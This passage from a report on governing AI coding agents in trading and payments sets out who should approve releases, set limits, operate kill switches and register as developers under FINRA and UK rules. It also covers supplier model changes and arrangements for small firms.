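| Order limits and payment caps | Head of risk, after a proposal from the trading or payments head | The desk may lower them; two people in risk may raise them | Anyone on the kill switch list | Internal audit, with trial orders and payments |
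| Kill switch and restart | Head of risk, with platform engineering maintaining the switch | Head of risk, but not during an incident | Trader or payments officer, engineer or risk officer on duty, each alone | Internal audit, by timing drills |
| Yearly review | Compliance | Chief executive | Chief executive, by closing a business | Internal audit |

### The author of code does not own its gate

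The developer can stop a release but can't approve one or choose the tests that decide it. A misunderstanding in the developer's instruction passes into the agent's code, so the developer and the agent both count as its author. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority asks for a similar separation in *Testing and deployment*, which says that a competent team that took no part in developing the code should test it.

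Knight's release supports the principle, since a second technician would probably have noticed the missing server. Moonwell's release shows the principle's limits. Several people and an AI tool reviewed that change, and 99.1 per cent of votes favoured it, but nobody ran the new feed and checked the price. The gate's owner has to produce new evidence, such as the result of a hidden test, instead of reading the same text as the author.

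The main alternative is to let the developer's team own its tests and the agent's permissions. That team knows the system best and would work faster, which is reason enough for an internal web page. With an order router, however, the people waiting for a release would also decide whether a failed test matters. The developer should be able to add tests and argue that an existing one is wrong, but the test engineer should decide.

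A firm might also let the head of trading approve releases, since European and UK rules let senior management designate who does. The head of trading knows what the router is supposed to do and should confirm the stated purpose. But many heads of trading can't read the code, and they have the most to gain from an early release.

### The person who profits from a limit does not set it

Suppose the head of trading in Example A receives 10 per cent of the desk's trading profit and bears none of the losses from software faults. Raising the exposure limit from $10 million to $20 million would bring in another $200,000 a year in profit, of which the head of trading would receive $20,000 and the broker would keep $180,000. It would also double the loss from a runaway router, from $0.69 million to $1.38 million. If such a fault happens once every two years, the higher limit adds $345,000 a year to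 the broker's average losses, leaving the broker $165,000 a year worse off.

Risk staff may set limits too low, because they get the blame for a loss and no credit for a profitable trade. The head of trading should therefore propose a limit and show which legitimate orders a lower limit would have blocked. If risk and trading can't agree, the chief executive decides in writing. Giving risk an absolute veto would be safer in the short term, but traders who can't appeal have more reason to look for a way around the limit.

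Citigroup's records suggest that the rule need not create much work. Its traders changed one size limit about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, but only 31 of those changes raised it. If traders had needed the risk team's approval only to raise the limit, the team would have received about two requests a month.

### One named person can stop trading without permission

Suppose three people are on duty, and each has a 90 per cent chance of responding to an alert within a minute, independently of the others. If any one of them is allowed to stop the router, the chance that someone can do so in that minute is 99.9 per cent. If two particular people have to agree, the chance falls to 81 per cent. Both figures overstate the chances on a day like Citigroup's public holiday, when several people may be away for the same reason.

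The engineer on duty should be able to stop the router without the trading head's consent. A needless stop can interrupt a hedge or annoy customers, but with no working limit, a minute's delay costs Example A's broker about $10 million, as much as 500 false alarms at $20,000 each. The developer may also be the first to realise that a change is wrong and should be able to call the engineer, who can stop the router without asking why the developer's manager hasn't called.

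The duty list should give one name for each role and shift, not an entry such as "trading support".

### Who checks the owners

Risk sets the limits, so internal audit should test them. Compliance is better placed to check that the approval files are complete and that the right people have the required registrations. A firm could have compliance test the limits as well, but the FCA found that compliance staff at some firms had little technical knowledge of trading algorithms. FINRA considers good communication between compliance staff and algorithm developers essential.

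The chief executive of a US broker must certify the market access controls every year but can't personally test them all. Each control's owner could sign a statement about it, attach the latest test result and list any known weakness. Audit could then repeat a sample of the tests, since signatures alone prove little. If agents make 300 changes a month, the software will change 3,600 times between certificates. The certificate is therefore more useful as a statement about how the firm controls changes than about the code on one day.

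### The US duty to register developers

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-06* (2015) proposed that the people responsible for a trading algorithm should register and pass an exam, as traders do. FINRA had seen algorithms that didn't check orders for accuracy or mark short sales correctly, and thought that developers who knew the rules might have prevented some of these faults. The SEC (2016) approved the rule, and FINRA announced it in Regulatory Notice 16-21.

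A broker must register whoever is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, and whoever supervises or directs that work day to day. If a head trader designs a strategy and a lead developer runs the team that codes it, both must register. Junior developers who write code to someone else's instructions don't have to, and neither does a chief technology officer who stays out of the daily work.

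The rule exempts a router only if it does nothing but pass whole orders to a market. Example A's router splits orders, so the rule covers it. A significant modification generally means any code change that affects the strategy's logic. Switching data feeds usually doesn't count, although ESMA treats it as a material change. Moonwell's loss came from a change to a price feed, so a firm has good reason to use ESMA's wider definition when deciding which changes need a named developer.

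Each registered developer also needs a registered supervisor, who may be outside the developer's usual reporting line. At many brokers, that supervisor could be the head of trading. This satisfies the rule, but the firm should still have someone else approve releases.

FINRA's rule applies only to brokers. The engineer who asks an agent to rewrite Example B's retry logic doesn't need to pass an exam, even though a mistake could send $3 million to the wrong people or send it twice.

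### Who is the developer when an agent wrote the code?

According to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Peeks Behind the Trading Algorithms Curtain* (2016), the rule is based on the idea that humans conceive and build all algorithms, and that those people should be qualified and easy to identify. An agent can't take an exam, and the duty to register applies only to people who work for or with the broker.

Under the rule, the developer of agent-written code is probably whoever decides what the agent should build and accepts the result. If a broker hires another company to build an algorithm to order, the person at the broker who directs that company has to register. Comparing the agent to a junior developer leads to the same person, because the lead developer who directs the junior has to register. This is an inference, since the rule was written before coding agents existed.

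A broker would struggle to argue that the agent's supplier is the developer. The SEC order excuses a broker from registering anyone for the design of an algorithm that a third party developed entirely by itself, but an agent works from the broker's instructions, so its code is much more like a custom order. Even with an off-the-shelf algorithm, the person who monitors its performance must register.

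Some cases are less clear. If a junior engineer pastes the lead developer's request into an agent, the lead developer is still primarily responsible. If an agent starts work by itself after a nightly test fails, nobody has instructed it, so the firm's inventory should name a person for each system who is responsible for such changes. The change should wait if that person is away.

#### Whether the developer must understand the code

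The SEC order says the rule is meant to ensure that a registered person knows both the strategy and its technical implementation well enough to judge whether the product is designed to comply. But the exam tests knowledge of securities rules, to the same standard as for other traders. A trader who can't program could pass it, ask an agent for a strategy and approve code they can't read. That would probably satisfy the exam requirement but defeat the rule's purpose.

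A practical test of the developer's understanding is whether they can explain, without the agent's help, when the program stops sending orders or payments, what it does when data is missing, and how to switch it off. The approver then picks three difficult cases, the developer predicts the results, and a test server runs the cases. Requiring the developer to understand every line would be too much, since lead developers don't read every line their teams write.

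In Example B, one case would be a lost reply from the bank. A developer who predicts a second payment has found the fault, while one who predicts a single payment learns from the test that they don't understand the code.

As agents improve, they may understand a router better than the developer does, and hidden tests or proofs may give stronger evidence than any explanation. Requiring developers to explain the code would then slow releases for less benefit. It would still help during an incident, when somebody has to decide within seconds whether a strange pattern of orders is intentional. Deutsche Bank holds developers responsible for the code they commit, but developers who don't understand that code can do little more than take the blame when it fails.

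### Senior managers in the UK

The UK places responsibility higher in the firm. Its senior managers regime dates from 2016, according to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), and is meant to hold individuals accountable. Regulators can penalise a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

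The PRA expects the boards of the firms it supervises to identify the senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading and to understand the most important risk controls. Firms should also assign owners for the kill switch, the risk controls and the inventory of algorithms. They should review every incident, including any case where a control doesn't work as intended. By that definition, Citigroup's disabled duplicate check had been an incident since January 2021, four months before it let through a large number of orders.

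Coding agents can make it unclear where one senior manager's responsibility ends and another's begins. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that UK regulators don't want a separate senior manager for AI, and suggests that attention may fall on the chief operations officer. The heads of trading and operations might then each assume the other is responsible for agent-written code. A trading firm could make the trading executive responsible for what the algorithm does, whoever wrote it, and the operations executive responsible for the agent's access and the release pipeline.

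How much these managers need to know about AI is less settled. HCR Law asks whether a general understanding of a tool is enough or they also need to know its more complex features. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026, with governance and accountability among the main topics, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). A month later, the FCA set out expectations for AI agents. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulated firm and its senior management remain accountable even when another company supplies the technology.

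A senior manager should know, without having to read the router's code, which controls stand between the agent and live money, who owns each one, how much the firm could lose if it failed, and when someone last tested it.

### Outside suppliers

The US requirement of "direct and exclusive control" concerns who operates and adjusts a broker's limits. A broker can therefore buy a program that enforces its limits, even if a model at the supplier wrote part of it, as long as only the broker's staff can change the settings. The broker should turn off automatic updates, because a supplier that can install a new version at will can change what the program blocks. Before using each version, the broker should check that it blocks forbidden orders.

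A control that sends every order to a supplier's AI model for a decision is harder to defend. The supplier could update the model, and the control would start accepting orders it used to refuse, even though nobody at the broker had changed a setting. That seems incompatible with the broker's exclusive right to adjust its controls. But SEC staff let a broker supplement the required controls with others that it doesn't exclusively control. A supplier's model could therefore flag unusual orders while the broker's own program enforces the thresholds.

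SEC staff judge whether a supplier is independent of the broker's customer by looking at ownership and at any other important business relationship that could interfere with the supplier's work. It is probably harmless for a hedge fund and its broker to subscribe to the same coding agent. But if the fund is a major investor in the company whose model wrote the broker's limits, the broker needs to examine that company's independence much more closely.

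#### When the supplier changes the model

Platform engineering should decide when to switch to a new model, with the risk team's agreement. A new model doesn't alter code that is already live, but the next change will in effect come from a different developer. The firm should keep using a fixed version where the supplier allows it. Before a new version works on live-money code, the firm can give it some past tasks and compare the results. If developers each chose their own model, they could use the newest one sooner, but the firm would have trouble telling which results still applied.

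A new version of an AI reviewer needs its own test, because the old version's success rate doesn't apply to it. At about $3 a review, testing the new version on 50 of the firm's past bugs would cost about $150. If the old version found 36 of the bugs and the new one finds 30, the difference could be chance. A fall to 20 would be a good reason to keep the old version.

FINRA expects brokers to supervise everything they outsource, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). For generative AI, Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025) adds regular testing and continued monitoring of prompts and outputs. A contract can make this easier by requiring, for example, 30 days' notice of a new model and access to the old one until the notice period ends. Suppliers may refuse such terms to small customers, who then need to be able to stop using the agent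 until they have tested the new version.

### Versions for smaller users

A small firm can't assign a different person to every role in the ownership table, and someone working alone has to fill almost all of them. The same principles can still guide who does what.

| Task | Five-person trading firm | Individual who trades through a broker's programming interface | Blockchain protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
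| Direct the agent | First engineer | The individual | A named contributor |
| Approve the release | Second engineer | The individual, a day later | Voters, after outside reviewers have run the change |
| Set the limits | Finance manager | The individual while the market is closed, plus the broker | A risk manager, within a range that voters set |
| Stop the system | Any of the five | The individual or the broker | Any one of several key holders |
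| Check the controls | An outside auditor | The individual, using the broker's statements | Outside auditors |

The five people in the first column are a chief executive, a trader, a finance manager and two engineers. The engineers will often review each other's work and may become too lenient, so someone from outside should test the controls once a year. The FCA found that some trading firms have external auditors review their self-assessments, and considered this good practice. When either engineer is away, the firm shouldn't release live-money changes. The chief executive probably owns much of the firm and profits from a higher limit, so the firm should also ask its broker or bank for a cap that the chief executive can't raise alone.

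Someone working alone can't separate duties between people but can separate them between accounts and over time. The trading program should use an account that holds only what its owner can afford to lose, with no borrowing or short selling. The bot that lost about 40 per cent of a $50,000 account would have lost about $2,000 if the account had held $5,000. The coding agent should work with a simulated account and have no access to the live account's key. Waiting until the next day to approve a change or raise a limit also helps, because people make worse decisions when trying to win back a loss.

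According to Business Quarter, the FCA's advice to consumers who use AI agents includes approving each transaction or setting limits in advance. Approving each trade suits someone who makes a few large trades a month. A program that trades hundreds of times a day needs limits, and its owner needs to know how to cancel its key from a phone.

A blockchain protocol may have no broker, bank or chief executive to refuse a transaction, so its own code has to enforce limits. The people who vote on those limits may also profit from them, for instance by borrowing more. An independent risk manager could choose each limit within a range that voters approve. The manager could lower a limit immediately but raise it only after a delay. The coding agent should hold none of the keys that can change or pause the protocol.

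Moonwell had part of this arrangement. Its risk manager could cut the borrowing limit at once but could not correct the price. A power to pause liquidations would have helped, but if prices really are falling, a pause lets bad loans grow. One solution is to let any key holder switch to a backup price feed that voters have approved in advance, and to require several key holders to switch back. Some protocols give nobody the power to change or pause them, which protects users from a dishonest key holder but requires every limit to be right before launch.
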